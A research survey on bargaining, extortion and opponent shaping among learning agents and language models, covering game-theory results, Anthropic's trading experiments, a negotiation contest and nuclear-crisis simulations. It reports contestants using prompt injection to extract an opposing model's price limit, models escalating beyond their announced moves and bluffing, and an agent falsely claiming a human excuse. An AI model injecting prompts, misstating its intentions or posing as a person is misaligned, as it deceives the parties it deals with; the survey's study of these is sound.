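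These 2021 experiments used simple tables and neural networks, and the agents knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators usually don't. Later simulations by Martin and colleagues show that learners can arrive at a common rule for dividing gains that nobody gave them, but the simulations covered only learners trained together. The 2024 result on programs that can read each other's code might help agents trained apart avoid the worst failures, but the agents would still have to decide whose idea of a fair split to follow.

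## Learners that exploit the other side's learning

A learner facing a program that always demands 60 hours learns to accept 40, even if nobody designed the program to teach it that. A designer who knows that the other side learns can do this deliberately, by building a program that chooses each action partly for its effect on what the other side will learn.

Bidders in US auctions of radio spectrum used their bids to signal to rivals, because the law barred them from negotiating with each other. Stone and Littman's *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* gives the example of two bidders competing for licence 63, one of whom is also about to win licence 37 for $1 million. The other bids $1.1 million for licence 37 and $13,000,037 for licence 63. From the last two digits, the first bidder can infer that its rival raised the price of licence 37 because they are competing for licence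 63.

### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, distinguished leaders from followers. A follower, such as a Q-learner, looks for the best response to what the other side is doing and assumes that its own behaviour does not affect the other side. This makes the follower easy to lead, because a leader that can predict the follower's best response to each of its own strategies can pick the strategy whose response suits the leader best.

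Their first leader, Bully, works out the follower's best response to each action it could take, then repeats the action that gives it the highest payoff against that response. If two agents are dividing 100 hours, Bully demands 99, like the proposer in the ultimatum game.

Their other leader, Godfather, offers a deal and punishes refusal. It picks an outcome that gives both sides more than their security level, the most a side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. It plays its part of that outcome in the first round and after every round in which the other side played its own part. Otherwise, it holds the other side down to its security level in the next round, even at a loss to itself. The deal need not be fair; in the demand game, where the security level is zero, Godfather could offer 10 hours and keep 90.

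Littman and Stone tried both leaders in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Either player can retaliate for a defection in later rounds. Godfather's strategy here is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move.

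They also used a version of chicken, in which each side can yield or hold firm. Each gets 3 if both yield and 1 if neither does. If only one yields, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. The table shows what three opponents earned per round against a Q-learner that remembered its own last action, after it had learned for 25,000 rounds.

| Opponent | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Another such learner | 1.20 | 2.87 |
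| Bully | 1.20 | 3.37 |
| Godfather | 2.95 | 2.95 |

Bully did best in chicken, where the learner gave way and received a payoff of about 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, both Bully and the learner defected. Godfather got the learner to cooperate in both games.

Threats worked much less well against a learner with no memory. Godfather averaged only 1.38 against it in the prisoner's dilemma, because the learner couldn't connect a punishment with what it had done a round earlier. The learner still gave in to Bully in chicken, as the other learner did. A poor memory therefore protects an agent from threats but not from an opponent that refuses to yield, and it can also keep the agent from getting a good deal.

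The two leader strategies, Bully and Godfather, both rely on the other side adapting. In chicken, two Bullies get 1 each, while two Godfathers cooperate. Godfather's punishments can also lower its own score. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues look for behaviour that punishes the other side enough while preserving as much of the punisher's own score as possible.

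### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Tit-for-tat treats both sides equally. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that look similar but give one side a larger share. Both players get 1 from mutual defection, so we can count anything above 1 as a gain from cooperating. An extorter can enforce the following relation over a long game, whatever the other player does:

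extorter's score − 1 = χ × (victim's score − 1)

The number χ (chi) is the extortion factor. To enforce a factor of 3, the extorter only has to remember the last round and cooperate with the probabilities in the second column:

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change in its cooperation | Its gain minus 3 × victim's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
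| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the extorter's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. Every number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column averages zero too. The extorter's average gain is therefore three times the victim's.

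If the victim always defects, the extorter soon stops cooperating and both get 1. If the victim always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, so the victim gets about 1.91 and the extorter about 3.73. The victim can't do better against a fixed extorter, although two players who always cooperated would get 3 each. A longer memory doesn't help the victim.

The extorter's gain is limited because the victim needs some reason to cooperate. If the factor rises from 3 to 10, the extorter scores 4.13 against a fully cooperative victim, which scores 1.31. The extorter's score stays below 4.34 however large the factor is.

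Press and Dyson simulated a victim that kept making small changes to its strategy, each of which raised its own score. Against an extorter with a factor of 5, the victim ended up cooperating fully in every run, scoring 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94. They had no proof that this always happens.

A victim that realises the extorter could change its strategy can also defect, at a loss to both, and hope for better terms, as in the ultimatum game. This works only if the extorter is paying attention. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", in Press and Dyson's phrase, it has in effect committed to that strategy, and resistance only hurts them both.

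Extorters do badly against each other. If each enforces a gain three times the other's, both gains must be zero. Extorters that could recognise each other might avoid this, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would not last, because opposing strategies would evolve to counter it. The theory is most complete for games that go on forever. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, note that researchers understand it less well when players discount the future or have long memories.

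### People often resist

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against one of four computer programs, without telling them what they were playing against. According to a later reanalysis in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, the payoffs were Press and Dyson's, in units of 10 euro cents. Two programs were extorters, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were "generous" and also tied the program's score to the student's, but in a way that never left the program ahead on average.

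With all four programs, people could expect to earn the most by always cooperating. They cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but in only 34.2% with the extorters. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extorter never cooperated.

The extorters earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs. The stronger extorter averaged 19.2 cents a round, about half of the 37 it would have earned if people had given in fully, while the stronger generous program averaged 23.7. Someone who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the stronger extorter lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9.

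A dislike of unfairness is probably part of the explanation, since more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. People may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating earned them more, but they did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. An ordinary Q-learner has no dislike of unfairness unless its designer puts one into its reward.

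People also try to extort each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down. In the experiment reported in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extorters earned more than generous players only with a €10 bonus. Their partners often defected in response, but the extorters didn't become more cooperative.

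Extortion paid better when one side had more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the stronger player could have a partner replaced, which made it riskier for the partner to resist. Of 29 stronger players, 13 became extorters. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the stronger players who didn't extort, while their partners got 16.1 instead of 22.1.

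### Shaping the opponent's next step

Press and Dyson's extorter has a fixed strategy, but an agent can also keep learning while taking the other side's learning into account. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The first such method was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

Let *p* and *q* be numbers that describe A's and B's strategies, and let VA and VB be the two agents' average results. An ordinary learner A changes *p* in whichever direction raises VA(*p*, *q*), as if *q* were fixed. LOLA instead tries to raise

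VA(*p*, *q* + α × ∂VB/∂*q*)

The added term is the step B is about to take. The derivative ∂VB/∂*q* measures how much B would gain by increasing *q*, and α is B's learning rate. B's step depends on *p*, so A can influence it.

In the earlier game, each agent can lock in a demand for 70 hours. Suppose each currently locks with probability 50%, and an ordinary learner raises or lowers this probability by one percentage point for every hour by which locking does better or worse on average than staying flexible. Locking brings 35 hours on average and staying flexible brings 40, so B, an ordinary learner, is about to cut its probability of locking to 45%. A would do the same if it were also an ordinary learner.

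With LOLA, A also calculates how a change in its own probability will affect B's next step. If A locks one percentage point more often, locking becomes half an hour worse for B, so B will cut its own probability by an extra half point. B's cut gains A about 0.23 hours, while A's additional locking loses it only about 0.03. With the same step size, A therefore raises its probability to 70%. After three such steps, A always locks and B never does, so A gets 70 hours and B gets 30.

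If both agents use LOLA, each raises its probability of holding firm because it expects the other to back down. Both go from 50% to 70%, then to 90% and 100%, at which point the talks always fail. Two ordinary learners would have settled at 40% and averaged 42 hours each. The LOLA agents miscalculate because each treats the other as an ordinary learner.

LOLA did much better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two learners that used it arrived at tit-for-tat. But it requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, accounts for only the opponent's next learning update, and relies on estimates that are often noisy. Later methods avoid some of these problems. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, from 2022, treats a whole series of games as one long game, so the learner can find out what works after its opponent has updated many times.

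Another method, Advantage Alignment, builds in a kind of reciprocity. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which adds a term to an agent's usual estimate of how good an action is. This term multiplies how well things have gone for the agent so far by how good the action is for the other side. An agent that has done well therefore favours actions that help the other side, and one that has done badly favours actions that hurt it.

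Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to serve as a learning rule. Once deployed, it has access only to its own experience and payoffs and the moves both sides have made, yet its behaviour is consistent with opponent shaping. It had the best average score in a tournament of five games against established shaping methods, some of which had access to their opponents' strategies or parameters. It also did best when paired with a copy of itself, but this is less surprising because Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the pair's average score during training. Rival companies' agents would not normally share rewards this way.

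### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could shape another's learning. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They played games of 20 rounds and chose each move by producing a single word or letter. The ordinary learner updated its parameters after every game, while the shaper updated only after every five games and was rewarded for its total over all five. The shaper also saw a count of the earlier outcomes in those five games.

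| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector got 4 instead of 5. The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. It held that lower rate for a while to keep its opponent cooperating, then reduced it again. It earned more than any Press-Dyson extortion strategy could have. Its opponent got only 0.10, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. Press and Dyson's victim gains something by giving in, but this opponent would have done better if it had never learned.

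The chicken game is closer to bargaining. If both yielded, each got 2. If only one yielded, it got 1 and the other got 3, and if neither did, both lost 5. When two ordinary learners played, one ended up yielding, but which one varied between runs. The shaper became aggressive early in training and got its preferred outcome every time.

Shaping also helped both players in the stag hunt, where each gets 4 if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Ordinary learners usually settled for hunting hares, which earned them 1 each. The shaper led its opponent to the better outcome, which was also the best one for the shaper.

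Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the extra information alone could explain these results. In chicken, an ordinary learner that saw a count of earlier outcomes from the current game averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, which looked like shaping. But when they changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, which also changed the opponent's initial habits, the better-informed learner got 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. The shaper won against the opponent with either set of letters.

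The experiments used only one small model, and the players couldn't talk to each other. Shapers played only against ordinary learners, so we can't tell from the results what two shapers would do in chicken.

### Agents that adapt within a single game

In these experiments, the opponent learns by changing its parameters between games. A language model can also adapt during a conversation without changing its parameters, because it responds to everything in the conversation so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether in-context learning leaves an agent open to shaping in the same way.

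The agents were small networks that, like language models, read the whole history of a game before each move. They played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected; if only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other got −1. Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a simple program that cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they were facing.

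Weis and colleagues trained agents with a standard form of trial-and-error learning and with a method they devised, in which the network simulated the next 15 rounds before each move and favoured moves that turned out well. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

The agents ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues either removed the random programs from training or told the agents at the start which opponent they faced. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to learn how to adapt during the game, so another agent has no adaptation to shape.

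To find out why varied opponents led to cooperation, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to identify each opponent during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by behaving in a way that made cooperation look like the best response. It averaged about 0.9 per round with the simulation method and 1.25 with the standard one.
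3. They paired two of these extorters and let both continue learning. Each pushed the other towards cooperating during a game, and their parameter updates then reinforced the change.

For comparison, an extorter with a factor of 3 would get about 1.29 in this game against a victim that gave in fully. The extorter that scored 0.9 did better than its victim but worse than the 1 that each player would have got from steady cooperation. Weis and colleagues suspect that the agent that scored 1.25 had found a more complicated way to exploit its opponent than ordinary extortion.

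Extorters with fixed strategies get stuck in mutual defection, but these agents could still adapt, so each both extorted the other and was extorted. The result was less reliable with the standard training method, where pairs of extorters first moved towards cooperation but some later fell back into defection. In the full experiment, where agents met both kinds of opponent from the start, they tried to extort each other early in a game and became more cooperative as it went on.

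### Many deals instead of one

In the prisoner's dilemma, if each agent succeeds in pushing the other to cooperate, the outcome suits them both. In bargaining, mutual pressure doesn't settle who gets the larger share. Suppose A and B can each demand 40 or 60 of the 100 hours. Each gains by pushing the other towards 40. If both succeed, 20 hours go unclaimed and either can gain by asking for more. If neither succeeds, both demand 60 and get nothing.

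Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA in their 2021 bargaining experiments. Agents trained separately with LOLA failed to coordinate even in the simplest game, where neither side has a reason to betray the other, because each could have learned a different way to cooperate. The researchers point out that LOLA would also fail in a symmetric version of that game, although a shared coin toss would be an obvious solution.

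An adaptive agent's vulnerability to exploitation is more likely to carry over to bargaining than its tendency to cooperate. An agent that finds its best response within a few rounds will soon give in to an opponent that never accepts less than 60. The shaper's success in chicken also suggests this.

An agent could protect itself by checking its results against what it can guarantee on its own, and by refusing to go along with the other side once those results fall below that level. This would have helped the language model that got 0.10 when it could have had 1. But in the demand game, the check protects an agent only up to the value of its fallback, so Bully could still leave an agent that has no fallback with just 1 hour.

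## What language models concede in trade

Most trades between strangers end after a few messages, so neither side has much time to shape how the other learns. What a language-model agent concedes in such a trade depends largely on which model it runs on, its user's instructions and how its maker trained it. Researchers have varied all three, mostly with models that their makers have since replaced.

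### A market run by Claude

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that each person got a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled in the company's Slack channels without consulting their owners. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods.

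One item was a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. The buyer's agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, said in its first post that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. Each conceded $10, although the buyer's agent had already disclosed that it could pay more than $75.

Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Haiku sold one bike for $38, less than Opus got for the same bike from the same buyer.

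The table shows Anthropic's estimates of how much a person gained by having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
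| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |

The average item sold for about $20, so the better model was worth about an eighth of the price to either side. Anthropic acknowledges that some of this advantage may come from finding better trading partners, since the agents chose whom to deal with. For example, when selling a lab-grown ruby, Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35, while Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Because buyers were competing, we can't credit the whole $30 difference to Opus's firmness.

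If the two price effects simply add up, they almost cancel when both sides have Opus, and the price would be only 23 cents higher than if both had Haiku. A person took part in about five deals in the real run, so being the only one to upgrade would have gained them roughly $14 in better prices, nearly all of it at the expense of the people they traded with. Most of that gain would disappear once everyone had upgraded, though anyone who went back to Haiku would still lose. By contrast, both sides can gain from the extra deals, since those trades would otherwise not have happened.

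### Losing without noticing

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in each of the four runs and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. If they had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

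The survey included so few people that it could have missed a modest preference for Opus. But such losses are easy to miss. Someone ranking two sets of goods probably cares more about whether they got the snowboard than about paying $2 too much for it. Someone whose broken bike sells for $38 has no reason to think the price unfair unless they know that another agent could have got $65. Owners who don't notice the loss have no reason to replace the agent or give it firmer limits, so the weaker agent may keep conceding.

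### Telling an agent to be tough

Some participants in Project Deal asked for a friendly agent, partly because they would be trading with colleagues. Others wanted a hard bargainer, and one told his agent to open with lowball offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but nearly all of that difference was explained by the asking prices they had named in their interviews, which were about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the gain was about $1 and could be due to chance. Aggressive sellers were not detectably more likely to sell an item. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which was also well within the range of chance.

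This result is weaker than it may sound. For buyers, the estimate and its p-value imply a range from about $3.50 less to about $4.50 more per item, so an aggressive instruction could have saved a buyer as much as the better model did. For sellers, the comparison adjusts for the asking price, but opening with a higher price is already a way of bargaining harder, and the adjustment removes that effect. The experiment therefore suggests that asking for an aggressive style added little once the seller had named a price.

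People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have owned different goods or valued them differently. Opus, by contrast, was assigned at random in the mixed runs.

### Warm agents and dominant agents

A much larger experiment found that the wording of instructions does matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, organised mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each exercise. Altogether, 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations.

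Some exercises were purely distributive, such as haggling over the price of a used chair. Others involved a rental or employment contract with several terms, so both agents could gain by conceding the terms that mattered less to them. The organisers judged agents by the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created, the impression they left on the other side and how few turns they took.

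OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic and understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being assertive and forceful in pressing one's own needs. A prompt can score high on both, for example by telling an agent to thank the other side for every offer and never go below $80. One researcher independently rated some of the prompts as a check.

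Warm agents reached more deals than cold agents and claimed more in the price negotiations. They also earned more points across all the contract negotiations, but only because they reached a deal more often. In the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents.

Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its rental negotiations and earns 48 points from each deal, while a cold one closes 75% and earns 54. The warm agent averages 43.2 points per negotiation and the cold one 40.5. The cold agent would need 57.6 points from each deal to match the warm one. High demands in the Nash demand game involve the same trade-off.

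Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal. In the price negotiations, they also claimed more on average even when failed talks counted as zero, so holding out was worth the risk there. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of dominance on the other overall outcomes, such as the value created in contract negotiations.

They trace the impasses of dominant agents to how the conversations went. Dominant agents expressed less gratitude, used less positive language and talked for longer, perhaps because they were less willing to compromise. Longer conversations more often ended without a deal. Warm agents thanked the other side more often and asked more questions, which can reveal a trade that suits both sides. However, length may not be what causes the failures, since two agents with almost no room for a deal will probably talk for a long time and fail whatever their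 manner.

The organisers did not assign warmth at random, so a contestant who thought of telling an agent to be friendly may also have given it better advice on when to accept an offer. The contest also directly rewarded making a good impression, which gave contestants a reason to write warm prompts whether or not warmth brought better terms. But the results for warmth and dominance did not depend on each other, which suggests that a designer can make an agent friendly without making it concede more on price.

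Some contestants used tactics that have no close equivalent in bargaining between people. One was prompt injection, in which an agent sends text that the other model may mistake for an instruction, such as one to reveal its lowest acceptable price. Others told their agents to hide their strategy. An agent that learns the other side's limit without disclosing its own gains the same advantage as the better-informed traders in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions.

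### Ruthlessness in a book swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the company's earlier market in a more controlled form. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten of the books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents represented the employees.

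Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article, reports on an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded books for 201 participants. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku to Opus improved results by about 0.12, six times as much. Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so it could compare the two effects more directly than in Project Deal.

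Ruthlessness may have gained so little because the agents often didn't know what their owners wanted. After the interview, an agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that fights for the book it thinks its owner prefers would therefore improve the owner's position 61% of the time and worsen it 39% of the time. If the gains and losses are equally large, it achieves on average only 22% of what it would if it knew the owner's taste perfectly. Anthropic likewise attributes most of the market's shortcomings to missing information about the participants, not to how the agents traded.

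Even without pressure from the other side, an agent can concede something valuable because it doesn't know that its owner wants it. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers suggest that trading agents may need certification, as human brokers do, and a test of whether they have understood their client.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about instructions

The competition found clear effects of wording, Project Deal found none, and Project Swap found a small one. These results are compatible, because 180,000 negotiations can clearly reveal a small effect that is undetectable among 69 people.

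The instructions also differed in strength. Contestants at MIT wrote whole strategies, which could include what to open with, when to concede and what to ask. They tested these against one another and revised them after a preliminary round. In Project Deal, a request for aggression was one part of a brief interview, and Claude supplied the rest of the strategy for both friendly and aggressive owners. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

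Warmth helped in the competition, while ruthlessness helped slightly in the book swap. This difference is harder to explain, but one likely reason is what happened after a refusal. In the competition, two agents had to agree with each other or get nothing from that negotiation. On the book swap's open trading floor, an agent that turned down one offer could look for another partner, so it lost less from an impasse. The ruthless agents also met many opponents instructed to care about everyone's result, and they would have no such accommodating opponents to take advantage of in a market where every agent was ruthless.

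The claim that the model matters more than the instructions also depends on which models and instructions we compare. Anthropic compared its most and least capable models. Two leading models from rival companies might differ far less, and having a full negotiating strategy rather than none might matter far more than being told "be ruthless" rather than "be considerate". Anthropic's comparison is still the relevant one for a customer with a weak model, and telling that model to be tough did little to close the gap with the stronger one.

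In a *Financial Times* interview quoted by Realtid, Vaccaro describes two possible effects on inequality. Good agents could negotiate well for people who could never afford a human representative. But if the strongest models go mainly to those with the most money, the gap in bargaining power could grow. In Project Deal, the wider gap would mean thousands of people losing $2 or $3 at a time to traders with better agents.

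### Training a model to concede less

A model follows instructions only as far as it is able and inclined to. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that companies train assistants to be open, agreeable and keen to reach consensus, which makes them poor representatives when someone else wants the opposite of what the user wants. They report that leading models often abandoned a contested position after little resistance.

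They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model made by Alibaba, for six tasks. Two involved haggling over a price, one with Craigslist listings and the other in a simulated marketplace. In two more, the agents divided a set of objects or camping supplies. In the last two, they negotiated a job offer with five terms or chose a meeting time.

In the marketplace task, the score is the buyer's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal. The Craigslist score is the agent's share of the range between the buyer's target price and the listed price. The table shows both scores and the average over all six tasks. The trained results come from six versions of the model, one for each task.

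| Model | Craigslist | Marketplace | Average over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.389 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 0.583 | 0.838 | 0.619 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.540 | 0.804 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.577 | 0.727 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.746 | 0.985 | 0.708 |

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100. If every negotiation ended in a deal, the untrained model's marketplace score would correspond to paying about $93 on average, the trained model's to about $66, and GPT-5.5's to less than $61.

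GPT-5.5 took 98.5% of the surplus as a buyer in the marketplace, which complicates the claim that leading models give in too easily. The small trained model did not match it there. OpenAI's models did not become steadily tougher, since the buyer's share fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 and again to GPT-5.2. These scores also depend on the seller, because a buyer can get 98.5% only if the seller gives up almost everything. Two agents that both held out for that share would never make a deal.

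Training most visibly changed the opening offer. The share of the model's opening bids as a buyer that were below its own target price rose from 3% before training to 78% after. If an item is listed at $100 and the buyer's target is $60, a buyer that opens at $60 and then splits the difference pays $80, while one that opens at $40 pays $70. Negotiation researchers call this anchoring. It works even if the buyer later concedes as much as other buyers do, because the buyer starts from a lower price.

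### Which stage of training did what

Reinforcement learning, in which the model repeats whatever raised its score, was enough for the allocation, job and calendar tasks. It failed on Craigslist when Hua and colleagues started from the ordinary model, which rarely opened with a low bid and so had no successful low bids to learn from. The Q-learner that got stuck at 40 hours had the same problem.

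Hua and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate examples of the behaviour it lacked. Reinforcement learning that rewarded better prices then improved on the imitation. They used the same two stages for the marketplace task. Imitating Craigslist examples alone raised the model's average over the six tasks from 0.389 to 0.460.

The reward determines how far such a model will push. In the price tasks, every extra dollar adds the same reward, so the model has as much reason to take the last dollar of the surplus as the first. For dividing objects and negotiating a job, Hua and colleagues used a reward that rises fastest around a reference deal. When the agents divide objects, the reference is the best result a side can get from an efficient division in which neither side prefers the other's bundle. If that result is worth 0.6 to the agent, going from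 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.15 to its reward, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds about 0.08. The agent still gains by taking everything, but each step beyond the reference adds less.

The marketplace reward also gives a buyer zero whether it pays more than its limit or walks away. Training on this score therefore gives the model no incentive to leave rather than accept a ruinous price, although its owner would certainly care about the difference.

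Toughness carried over between similar tasks. Training on Craigslist alone raised the marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. But training the model to arrange meetings lowered its Craigslist score to 0.167 and its job-negotiation score from 0.479 to 0.311. A company that improves an agent's scheduling could unintentionally make it worse at haggling.

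When Hua and colleagues trained one model on all six tasks in turn, the order also mattered. The version that learned scheduling first ended with 0.580 on Craigslist and 0.803 in the marketplace, compared with 0.497 and 0.698 for a version that learned it last. However, the two sequences also differed in other ways.

They also taught the model to reason in steps, by working out what the other side wants, choosing a move, and predicting the reply. Copying this reasoning from examples worked better than copying the moves alone. Success in predicting the reply was associated with better negotiating results, but success in working out what the other side wants was not. A buyer who can predict that a seller will come down to $70 if refused once more knows to refuse, whereas knowing that the seller wants a high price is not much help, since all sellers do.

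### Small stakes and human manners

Agents in these experiments had little reason to hold out for the sake of later deals. Trading in Project Deal lasted only a week and half the items sold for $12 or less, while the book swap involved books that people were giving away. An agent that sells to the same customers every month might concede less, because its firm has a reputation to protect.

The models may also have been copying how people haggle. In Project Deal, one agent said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. If so, splitting the difference on a bike may be a habit picked up from human writing rather than a judgement about how far the other side would go. Warmth may also be an advantage because agents trained on human conversations respond well to thanks and questions, as the people in those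 conversations did.

These bargaining habits can change quickly. Hua and colleagues raised a small model's share of low opening bids from 3% to 78%. A company with many past deals to learn from could do the same to its own agents, while its customers' agents might still split the difference.

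## What language models do with threats

The agents in Anthropic's markets could refuse a deal but had little power to hurt the other side. Language models had that power in other experiments from 2026, where they acted as leaders of nuclear states, owners of competing vending machines, or representatives of drivers sharing a road.

### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

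Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 moves. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital. Each move had a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models received only the descriptions.

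Before moving, each model announced what it would do and could add a threat, such as to retaliate if the other side advanced. It could then do something else. Payne counted an announcement as matching the move if the two were within 50 points. GPT-5.2's announcements matched 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude usually did what it had announced when the move was small, but 70% of its moves between 200 and 500 points went further than it had announced.

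### How opponents responded to threats

Payne found 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated in the next turn after 27% of them. He concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the remaining 73% include opponents that carried on as before. He gives no matching figure for turns without a threat, so we can't tell whether threats made opponents more or less likely to back down.

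Threats from GPT-5.2 and Claude led to de-escalation about equally often (27% and 29% of the time), even though Claude followed through more often, which should have made its threats more effective. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to back them up. Claude described it in private notes as a systematic bluffer. One possible reason Claude's better record made little difference is that each side read the other's threat only in the following turn, when it also learned what the other side had done, so the action may have mattered more than the threat.

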